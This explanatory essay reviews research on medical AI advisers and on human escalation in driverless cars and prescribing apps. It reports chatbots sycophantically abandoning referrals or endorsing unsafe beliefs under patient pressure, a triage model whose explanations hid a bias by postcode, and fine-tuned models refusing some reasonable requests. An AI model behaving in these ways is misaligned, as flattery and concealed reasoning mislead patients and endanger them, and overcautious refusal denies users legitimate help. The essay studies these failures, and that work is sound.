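### Medication reviews on NHS records

AI systems are also better at detecting a problem than at fitting the solution to the patient. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested a system built on gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released that August. They gave it the records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside and asked it to find prescribing problems and propose a solution. They deliberately included many complicated cases. A clinician with expertise in medication safety then checked the results for 277 people.

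The clinician thought that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that needed action, and the system flagged all of them. It identified every problem correctly in 121 of these patients. It also proposed a fully correct solution for 71 of the 121, which is only about a third of the 206 who needed action. It correctly left alone 59 of the patients who needed no change, so it was completely right about 130 of the 277, or 46.9%.

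Normand and colleagues sorted the system's 178 failures into five patterns.

| Pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting confidently despite uncertainty | 51 | Told a woman to stop the contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether she was still pregnant |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Recommended preventive drugs for a frail woman near the end of life |
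| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Recommended urgently starting insulin for a woman with type 1 diabetes, who must already have been getting it from a hospital |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Took a brand of heart medicine for an opioid |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 | Advised stopping a woman's contraception first and discussing a replacement afterwards |

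The patient was a frail 80-year-old woman with coronary heart disease, heart failure and chronic kidney disease. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker. Guidelines recommend drugs like these for people with heart disease, so the system treated each as an omission and recommended restarting all four. The clinician thought this might be right for someone younger and more robust. For this patient, the clinician thought stopping the drugs looked like appropriate planning for the end of life, when controlling symptoms tends to matter more than following guidelines.

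The system had checked her medication against the guidelines one drug at a time. A doctor would probably wonder why she had stopped four drugs around the same time. In Weiner's terms, this is a red flag to ask about. The clinician also had to infer the reason, because the researchers had only coded data, not the doctors' full notes. She might have stopped because of side effects or because she misunderstood what someone told her.

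The system's instructions already covered some of these mistakes. It had been told to consider whether a patient was receiving end-of-life care, and told that very frail people don't necessarily need preventive drugs and that doctors often combine tablets of different strengths to reach a dose. It still told a woman taking 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, to stop the smaller one, although no single tablet contains the 3.75 mg she needed. Other instructions may have made the system overconfident, because they required a specific action and ruled out a specialist referral as an answer by itself.

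Normand and colleagues conclude that failures of contextual reasoning outnumbered factual errors by about six to one, but the ratio depends on how one classifies the failures. Not knowing which tablets exist, or that British hospitals often supply insulin pumps, is arguably a gap in knowledge. If we count all 30 failures about how care works as factual errors, the ratio falls to about two to one. Contextual failures would still be more common. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in leading models, where neglecting or failing to integrate context caused 35% to 48% of errors and applying guidelines too broadly caused another 22% to 32%.

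In the NHS study, the researchers estimated that about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it, and that one failure could have caused severe harm. But their only clinician saw the system's answers before judging the cases, which probably made the marking more generous. They compared four models, all small enough to run inside a secure NHS data environment. The largest did best, so today's leading models might do better.

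### Context switching

*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) explains why medical AI makes contextual errors and how it might avoid them. *Nature Medicine* published a later version in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*. Marinka Zitnik of Harvard Medical School is the project's senior researcher.

Some of the causes they describe are in the data. A model learns from particular hospitals, and the patterns it learns may not hold in places that keep records differently or see different diseases. Rare conditions and some groups of patients barely appear in the data. Hospitals can't easily solve this by taking turns training a shared model on their own patients, because the model might reveal private information from the patients' records.

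The models are also hard to adapt. Developers often train them for one specialty, so they can have a specialist's narrow view. Training them further for a new setting requires labelled examples from that setting. Prompting works only if the user knows what to mention, and looking up documents helps only if someone has written the right ones. Benchmarks don't reveal the problem because they mostly consist of exam questions and narrow tasks that leave out the complications of real care.

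Li and colleagues propose "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the situation as it answers, without further training. The model would first identify the relevant specialty, population and setting, who it is addressing, and what data it has. A supervising program would then activate the components suited to that situation, combine their results, and revise them as new information came in. For the man with asthma, one component might review his treatment while another checked his insurance and the price of his inhaler.

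Their paper contains no experiments, and its example cases are invented. They cite evidence that current models do badly outside the settings they were trained for, and many of the parts needed for a context-switching system already exist. But they haven't built one or shown that it would make fewer contextual errors.

In one of these cases, a patient who never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms. Li and colleagues argue that reminding the patient to book an appointment would be a contextual error, because the patient may live far away, have no childcare or be unable to miss work. They suggest a chatbot that monitors the symptoms at home and reports to the medical team. Monitoring might help, but it would not get the patient to the specialist, and nobody has asked which obstacle kept the patient away. A doctor who followed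 Weiner's four steps would ask, and could then arrange transport or a different appointment time.

A system can only switch to a context that it recognizes, so components for insurance and drug prices won't help the man with asthma unless something prompts the system to ask about his job.

### Giving the model the whole record

One remedy is to give the model the patient's medical record, so that it doesn't depend on what the patient thinks to mention. Several chatbots now let users connect their records. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Google group behind the Wayfinding AI, tested how much this helps by matching 2,257 health questions with 1,945 anonymised American records. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question with no record, with a short summary of the person's details, conditions and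 medicines (about 270 words on average), and with the full clinical notes (about 13,000 words on average).

| | No record | Summary | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, rated by clinicians (−1 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Helpfulness, rated by an AI on the same questions | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Answers with errors about time | n/a | 2.79% | 5.74% |

The record clearly made answers more helpful. One question was about the significance of tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. Without the record, the model gave a general explanation of the condition, but when the record was included, the answer was that this woman's heartbeat had been fast for some time and might help explain her other symptoms.

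The clinicians judged that the full notes added little or nothing, although the AI rater preferred them. The clinicians rated only 95 questions, so they might have missed a small benefit. They found no significant improvement in safety or accuracy from either kind of record.

Longer records also gave the model more chances to get the timing wrong. It sometimes treated discontinued drugs as current. When one person asked about a laboratory culture taken in November, the model linked it to an abscess and a course of antibiotics from August, although the antibiotics would have ended months earlier.

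Sometimes the crucial fact was in the record and the model didn't use it. It recommended physiotherapy to a woman whose notes said she had found it helpful but had stopped because it "got expensive". This is essentially Weiner's asthma case, except that the model didn't need to ask. The NHS system made a similar mistake with a 95-year-old man who had two ACE inhibitors on his medication list. It warned of a dangerous duplication, although a note explained that he was taking one only until the other came back into stock.

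A gap in the record can be harder to notice than an error. When someone asked about mammogram results, the model with the full notes correctly identified the results as missing, while the model with the summary made some up. *MedBeads* (2026) warns that a model with a partial record may still give a coherent answer, making it hard to tell what was missing.

Sayres and colleagues had an AI critic check each answer and revise any it flagged. This removed 98% of the errors about time. But the same automated rater found the errors and judged the corrections, so the figure may overstate how well the method works.

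Records can also mislead a model that reads them correctly. Research cited in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* found that nearly a third of the physical examination steps doctors recorded never took place. Doctors' opinions of their patients get into the notes too. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that stigmatizing language skews models' decisions. This includes blaming patients for their illness, casting doubt on what they say or describing them as difficult.

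An adviser needs to know some things that aren't in any record. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, observed 73 skin-cancer patients as they practised caring for a surgical wound with a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. Of the 160 questions that needed an answer, 41.9%, such as "Is this the tape?", depended on details of the patient's situation that weren't in the written procedure.

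Seven language models then answered the questions. Given only the conversation, they made errors in 68% of their answers on average. Adding the full procedure and a clinical handout reduced this to 55%. But including the later steps also made the models more likely to tell patients to move on before finishing the current one. The added material introduced this mistake into 35 answers and removed it from only seven.

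Models also told patients that they had the right object when the models couldn't see it. The medical expert's reference answers instead described the tape so that the patient could identify it. In a set that included some newer models, the models still made errors in 47.5% of answers on average when they were explicitly told not to jump ahead or guess at what they couldn't see. An AI judge did most of the marking in this study, and people checked only a sample of its verdicts.

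Sharing more context also means giving up some privacy. Sayres and colleagues cite a survey in which about a third of American adults had asked a chatbot about their health in the past year, and 41% of those had uploaded personal medical information. Their own results suggest that many people could share less. If a summary is about as helpful as the full notes, people don't need to hand over years of a doctor's observations for most questions. But a summary can leave out a crucial fact, and the researchers didn't ask people how they would weigh that risk against their privacy.

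### Guessing a person's circumstances

A model that lacks information about someone's life may fill it in from a stereotype. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested this with a single set of symptoms, the same one used in the earlier study of patients' gender: headache, blurred vision and nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure in the skull. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room 23% of the time when the patient mentioned living in one of the city's nicer postcodes, and 73% of the time when the patient lived in public housing. It rated the symptoms as about equally severe in both cases.

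Wong then removed everything except a US ZIP code. Across six pairs of rich and poor areas, Gemini sent 75.1% of patients from the poorer areas to the emergency room and 63.7% of those from the richer areas. None of its 2,100 explanations mentioned income or location, so nobody could have found the difference by reading them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable effect from the ZIP code, though Claude responded strongly when patients said they were uninsured.

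Gemini's advice can be defended, because someone without insurance may be unable to see a specialist next week, while an American emergency department has to treat them. A doctor who knew this might reasonably send them there. But a ZIP code is weak evidence of whether a particular person can get an appointment, and the model didn't reveal its assumption, so the patient couldn't correct it. Wong also points out that these symptoms need urgent attention whoever has them. Patients from rich areas arguably got the worse advice, because the model under-triaged more of them.

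In the straightforward version of Weiner's asthma case, the man has lost his job but can still afford his medicine. A doctor who assumed he couldn't would have addressed a cost problem that didn't exist and left his asthma undertreated. Asking whether he can afford the medicine avoids both this mistake and the opposite one of assuming that a patient can afford it when he can't.

The effect of demographic details seems to vary between tasks. Normand and colleagues added a line to each NHS record stating that the patient was White, Asian or Black, and their system's average score hardly changed. Similar averages can hide errors that cancel out, as they did in the MIT study of patients' wording. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) found that social details in a record, especially a person's occupation, interact with models' assumptions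 about gender. In one example, a model suggested menstrual problems for a patient recorded as male.

Instructions only partly correct this. Telling Gemini to ignore where patients lived reduced the gap between rich and poor areas from 11.4 to 5.8 percentage points, but widened it in the San Francisco Bay Area. A general appeal to fairness can make answers worse. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) tested 47 models and found that adding a sentence about equity led them to bring in demographic details that nobody had mentioned. In a small but consistent share of cases, this changed a correct answer to a wrong one. One model correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis, an inflammation of the thyroid, but switched to Hashimoto's disease when the sentence was added.

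## Telling what a person needs from what they ask for

An adviser who knows a patient's circumstances still has to decide what to help with. The patient's literal request is what they ask for, taken word for word. Their goal is what they hope to achieve with the answer. Their considered interest is what they would want for themselves if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. This may differ from what the adviser thinks is best, since two well-informed people can reasonably want different things.

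*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the poisoning of a 60-year-old man whose request to ChatGPT differed from what he needed. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to try eliminating chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

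He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood seemed to contain too much chloride because the test was registering bromide as chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

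Nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told the man, because his doctors never had the conversation log. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, though they think this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and mentioned that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Digital Trends reports that ChatGPT told the man to swap salt for sodium bromide, which goes further than the evidence.

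Suppose he asked the same question his doctors did. Bromide is a fair answer to the literal request, since it can replace chloride in some chemical uses. An AI serving his goal would have told him that the body needs chloride and that bromide is not a safe substitute in food. An AI serving his considered interest would have questioned the whole experiment, and might also have brought up the rest of his diet, which was so restrictive that the hospital found him short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. A good first step would have been to ask him what he wanted to use the substitute for.

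Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, and a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition. But someone asking about salt may not think of the question as medical.

### How training rewards agreement

A chatbot can also fail people by telling them what they want to hear. This tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy, and it can arise from training on human approval. In this training, human raters compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Accuracy affects the result only as far as the raters notice and care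 about it.

A small bias in the ratings can become a large one in the chatbot. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but raters prefer the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.2/β), where β controls how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. When β is 0.1, the odds rise more than sevenfold, so a chatbot that once gave the two answers equally often would give the agreeing one 88% of the time.

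Real training is messier than this, but the results are similar. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five widely used assistants across four tasks and concluded that training was the likely cause. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* cites an experiment in which models got much worse at simple arithmetic after a user stated that 1 + 1 = 956446.

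Sycophancy can keep people worried. Someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder might ask whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. A model may go along with the fear, list some very unlikely routes of infection, and offer reassurance. The person wants relief, but treatment works by letting them discover that what they fear doesn't happen.

### Requests that defeat their own purpose

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would comply with medical requests that contradicted facts the models could reliably state. They chose 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group whose researchers led the study, gives an example in *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*. The user says that Tylenol has new side effects and asks for a note telling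 people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is acetaminophen, known in Britain as paracetamol, so anyone who followed the note would still be taking the drug they meant to avoid.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied every time. The smaller of two Llama 3 models complied with 47 of the 50 requests, and the larger one with 29. (The press release gives the lowest compliance rate as 42%, but that was the larger Llama model's refusal rate.)

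Changing the instructions helped. When Chen and colleagues told the models they could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 requests and GPT-4 refused 32. When they also prompted the models to recall the relevant facts, each refused 47 and gave the right reason. But whoever writes such a prompt has to know in advance which fact the user has got wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this is impractical across the range of possible mistakes.

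The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama model on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. On cancer drugs that weren't in the training examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 of 100 requests to all 100, and Llama's rose from 30 to 99. Both models also improved on requests about singers, writers and places, so they had learned something more general than a list of drug names.

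Chen and colleagues conclude that this training didn't make the models refuse too much, and the models' scores on general and medical benchmarks hardly changed. But GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama with 12. The sample is small, but a chatbot that turned down a quarter of reasonable requests would be annoying to use. The models are several generations old, so their compliance rates are out of date, but the trade-off still matters to anyone who trains a model to push back.

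### Reluctant patients

Patients are more likely to resist sensible advice than to ask for something illogical. Obstructive sleep apnoea repeatedly stops a person's breathing during sleep, which can leave them dangerously drowsy by day. Diagnosis requires a sleep study, but the people who need one often play down their symptoms. At the European Respiratory Society's congress in September 2026, Ratneswaran and colleagues presented a study of how chatbots respond to people who do this.

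*AI chatbots cave under pressure on sleep apnea advice* (epocrates, 2026) describes a test of five free chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. Researchers wrote seven fictional patients, all of whom met the guidelines for referral. Each patient came in two versions with identical medical facts, one who cooperated and one who minimized the symptoms and resisted referral. The chatbots recommended specialist assessment in all 350 conversations with cooperative patients, but in only 225 of 350 (64.3%) with reluctant ones.

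Pairing the conversations isolates the effect of pressure. If the researchers had tested only reluctant patients, the chatbot might have dropped referrals because it didn't know the guidelines or because the cases were unclear. Its perfect score with cooperative patients rules out both explanations. Chance might explain a few of the 125 lapses, but not a gap that large. The pairs can't show which kind of pressure caused the lapses, since the reluctant patients both minimized their symptoms and resisted referral.

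The chatbots did worst where the danger was greatest. According to Mediafax, they stuck to their advice in only 22% of conversations with the reluctant patient whose apnoea seemed most severe, and in 32% with one who had already fallen asleep at the wheel. If each patient had an equal share of the conversations, the chatbots stuck to their advice in about 79% of those with the other five. A good adviser would need more persuading to drop a referral when the risk was higher. When the chatbots dropped the referral in cases with a driving risk, they usually didn't mention that risk either.

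Chatbots that gave the right advice did not always keep to it when patients were reluctant. The best kept its advice in 85.7% of these conversations and the worst in 55.7%, so a patient who dislikes one chatbot's answer can try another that is more likely to give way. No real patients took part, and the study doesn't show that chatbots have delayed anyone's diagnosis.

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tracks how a model's advice changes as a patient argues for an unsafe belief over five messages. Joy and Farhan wrote 600 of these conversations and tested 20 models, most of which anyone can download.

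| Message | What the patient does | Replies that agree with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites their own experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Says friends or family disagree with the model | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands that the model agree | 75.7% |

Agreement with the patient's unsafe belief rose most at the second message, when the patient had only mentioned their own experience. It dipped at the third message, but this wasn't much of an improvement, because 46.3% of replies to that message were ambiguous. Models agreed most often when patients resisted seeking care for worrying symptoms. GPT-5.4-Mini did best overall, but it agreed with the unsafe belief at least once in half of its conversations. Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced the share of conversations with at least one unsafe agreement from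 92.9% to 77.8%.

MedPRESS has no matching set of cooperative patients, so some of the change could come from the length of the conversation. Its rates are also much higher than those in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which found sycophancy in 6.99% of replies in longer conversations and 2.53% in single exchanges. GPT-OSS-120B, which appears in both studies, gave unsafe agreement in 34.9% of its MedPRESS replies but was sycophantic in only 0.41% of its multi-turn replies in the other study. Part of the gap probably comes from MedPRESS's relentless scripts and its rule that a reply supporting the patient's belief counts as unsafe even if it includes safe caveats. No single percentage can describe how sycophantic a model is, but both studies found that sycophancy increases as a conversation continues.

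### ChatGPT Health and the reassuring friend

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began the tests they describe in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They submitted 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. Half the versions included a remark about someone else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious."

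In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the remarks increased the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. The paper's abstract attributes this to family or friends playing symptoms down, but some of the remarks raised a false alarm. There were 40 shifts, eight of them in cases without a remark, and only 21 of the 40 were toward less urgent care. Nearly all the shifts that followed a remark stayed within the range the doctors accepted.

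The remarks had no detectable effect on clearly urgent cases. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that the chatbot advised less urgent care than required in 13.4% of these cases with a remark and 17.9% without one. One sentence about a friend's opinion puts much less pressure on a chatbot than a patient who keeps arguing does.

In the test's best-known result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 responses, but these covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, it never under-triaged. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases that people could safely manage at home, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment. Sycophancy probably isn't the main explanation, because a chatbot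 that was just trying to please would be unlikely to suggest appointments people didn't need.

In one scenario, the request did differ from the need. A 27-year-old reported suicidal thoughts but asked for help understanding some results. All 16 versions without test results triggered a crisis-line banner, but none of the versions with normal blood results did, although the danger was the same. Another scenario showed the opposite pattern, so the banner seems to have been generally erratic.

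OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design doesn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go, and called it misleading about real-world performance. A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. In the study, the researchers told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters even if it would normally have asked for more information.

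Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, found that this format can create errors. In the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia, so its real rate of under-triage remains uncertain. On respiratory questions, the under-triage rate for newer models ranged from 4.7% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 13.3% for Grok 4.1, according to *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*.

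The longer conversations OpenAI mentions let a chatbot ask about what the first message left out, but they also give a reluctant patient more chances to persuade it to drop good advice.

### When a patient says no

An adviser can also fail by never accepting a refusal. Adults who can understand and weigh a decision may refuse a test or treatment, even one that most people would accept. Someone might not want a sleep study because they have already tried the usual treatment, a mask worn at night, and couldn't stand it. A person near the end of life may not want to spend their time on tests. An adviser that keeps repeating the same referral ignores what matters to them, and they will probably stop listening.

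Every patient in MedPRESS is wrong, and every patient in the sleep-apnoea study needed a referral, so a model that never changed its advice would get a perfect score on both. But it would give bad advice to the frail woman in the NHS study who had stopped taking her four heart drugs, if she had stopped by choice.

A recommendation combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how much the risk and the remedy matter to this person. New facts should change the estimate. For example, a patient who had a normal sleep study last month may not need another. The judgement should reflect the patient's values, which only the patient can supply. Insistence alone should not change the estimate or the judgement. If a chatbot starts calling symptoms harmless because the patient is tired of hearing about them, it has let the patient's wishes change its estimate of the risk.

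When a patient makes an informed refusal, a good adviser accepts the decision without distorting the facts. The adviser asks for the reason, which may be a misunderstanding or a removable obstacle, and states what they still recommend and what could happen otherwise. They then offer the next-best option and explain when to reconsider. To the patient who fell asleep at the wheel, a chatbot might write: "It's your decision, and I won't keep pressing you. I still recommend a sleep study, because nodding off while driving can be a sign of serious sleep apnoea. Is the night in hospital putting you off? You may be able to do the test at home. I also advise you not to drive until you know the cause, and to see a doctor promptly if the sleepiness gets worse or you wake up choking."

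The driving advice should stay firm whatever the patient prefers, because other road users haven't agreed to take the risk. The chatbots that dropped the referral without mentioning the danger of driving weren't respecting an informed choice, because a refusal is informed only if the person knows what they are risking.

The person must also be capable of making the decision. The man with bromide poisoning was suspicious of the water staff offered him and tried to leave, but his doctors kept him in hospital because he was too ill to look after himself. They could examine him and watch how he behaved, whereas a chatbot would have had only his messages. Someone who is incapable of making a decision can still write a calm, clear message.

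## Calling on a human when the system is unsure

An automated driving system or an AI medical adviser that can't judge a case can pass it to a person. For this to work, the system has to detect when it is unsure, ask a question the person can answer, provide enough context, and act safely while it waits.

Software can give its confidence as a number, such as a 97% chance that the vehicle ahead is a school bus, and refer the case to a human when the number falls below a threshold. This helps only if the numbers are well calibrated, meaning that judgements rated at 97% are right about 97% of the time. A system that gives a wrong judgement a high rating won't refer the case. In the study of medication reviews on NHS records, acting confidently despite uncertainty was the most common kind of failure.

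What the system asks matters because the person answering hasn't been watching the scene. "Is this lane closed?" is quicker to answer than "What should the car do?", but it narrows what the person looks for. Someone checking the cones may not mention the police officer standing behind them.

Waymo calls the people who answer "fleet response" agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* reports that they get live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a 3D map of what its sensors detect. A doctor reviewing a chatbot's advice might get a transcript and some photographs. If the woman with the sore calf never told the chatbot about her hernia operation, the doctor won't know about it either, unless the doctor can ask her.

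A driverless car will generally stop while it waits for a human to help, as Philip Koopman explained to Fortune (2025). That is fine at the kerb but can be a problem in a junction, where other drivers take a delay as a sign of what the car intends to do. An AI medical adviser has to tell the patient what to do if they get worse before a clinician replies.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

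On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside did most of this correctly but still passed a stopped school bus in Austin. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the bus stopped on East Oltorf Street just before 8 a.m. to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

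Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, more than 1,000 miles away, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

The car had detected its own uncertainty and was waiting in a safe place. Its question was short and had a definite answer, but it covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could refer to either. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent answered "No" or describe what the agent could see, so the fault may lie with the agent, the pictures or the wording of the question.

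Asking a human made the outcome worse here because the car was already doing the right thing. The wrong "No" sent it past children boarding a bus, which was far worse than the delay of perhaps a minute that a wrong "Yes" would have caused an empty car. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that releases a car from a suspected school bus, or keep the car stopped for as long as its own cameras detect an extended stop arm. Either would cause some delay, but not much compared with the risk.

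The NTSB has not published a final report, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The board is also looking at the other Austin incidents.

### How referral affects the total error

Suppose that a system refers a share q of its cases to people and decides the rest itself. Let e_kept be the error rate in the cases it keeps and e_referred the error rate in the cases it refers. Then:

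total error = (1 − q) · e_kept + q · e_referred

A hypothetical system refers 5% of its cases to a human and gets 0.1% of the rest wrong. The human gets 4% of the referred cases wrong. In 100,000 cases, the system makes 95 errors in the 95,000 it keeps and the human makes 200 in the 5,000 referred, so the total error rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, or 0.295%. About two thirds of the errors come from the 5% of cases that are referred.

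| Change, per 100,000 cases | Errors in kept cases | Errors in referred cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 200 | 295 |
| The system makes no errors in the cases it keeps | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| People make half as many errors | 95 | 100 | 195 |
| The system refers 10% of cases, and rushed people get 8% wrong | 90 | 800 | 890 |

With these figures, halving people's mistakes would prevent slightly more errors than perfecting the software. A developer that tests only the software would therefore miss most of the errors.

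Referring cases to a human reduces errors only if the system would have made more errors on those cases itself. A high error rate in the referred cases doesn't show that referring them was a mistake, since they are the hard ones. Suppose humans get 200 of the 5,000 referred cases wrong. If the system would have got 10% of them wrong, referral prevents 300 errors. If it would have got only 2% wrong, perhaps because its default is to wait, referral adds 100.

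The formula counts every error equally, so a designer has to weight errors by the harm they do. It also leaves out the harm from delay, which can be large when many systems request help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the ordinary rule requires, but sometimes sends a person a request for confirmation before the car goes. That day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the stationary cars added to congestion on streets where police were already directing traffic by hand.

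Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it says they worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo doesn't give the number of requests or agents, or the length of the delays.

A queue like this can grow quickly. Ten agents who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If 1,500 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and a car that asks for help after two hours will wait half an hour. Agents who hurry to catch up will probably make more mistakes, as in the last row of the table.

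Staffing for an average day works when cars run into difficulty independently, but a power cut causes the same difficulty for every car. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone may have had to free particular cars before the rest could move. Remote assistance that handles each car separately isn't well suited to that.

The same emergency can cut the link to the people meant to help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire. A car therefore needs a safe plan that doesn't depend on getting an answer, and stopping where it is may not be good enough.

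Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the jam an "operational management failure". That seems mostly right, since Waymo decided when the cars should request help and how many people were available to respond. But the software was requesting help with something its own rule already covered.

Waymo responded by giving all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which lowers q in the formula. This makes sense for a question with the same answer at every junction, because one person can establish that the power is out and tell the whole fleet. The drawback is that nobody then checks the individual junction, where a police officer may be waving traffic through against the four-way-stop rule. Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, concluded more broadly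 in Insurance Journal that regulators need to set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote help.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that Utah had approved an app from Nolla Health that writes first-time prescriptions under three stages of physician review, with doctors checking less as evidence builds up. Doctors have time for this review because a prescription for acne can wait a day, whereas a remote agent has only seconds to answer.

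The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and covers adults with mild to moderate acne. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The app scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports that the AI refers the patient to a physician if it isn't confident enough to recommend a treatment. The company's chief medical adviser explains in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients also check in every week, and the app passes those who aren't improving to a clinician.

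| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

These details come from the company's announcement, as quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). KDXU calls the final samples weekly, but HealthDay also calls them monthly.

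To move to the next stage, Nolla needs the state's written approval, at least 95% agreement with the physicians, and no serious harm to any patient. The app must also never miss a "hard stop", a reason a patient shouldn't have the drug at all, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

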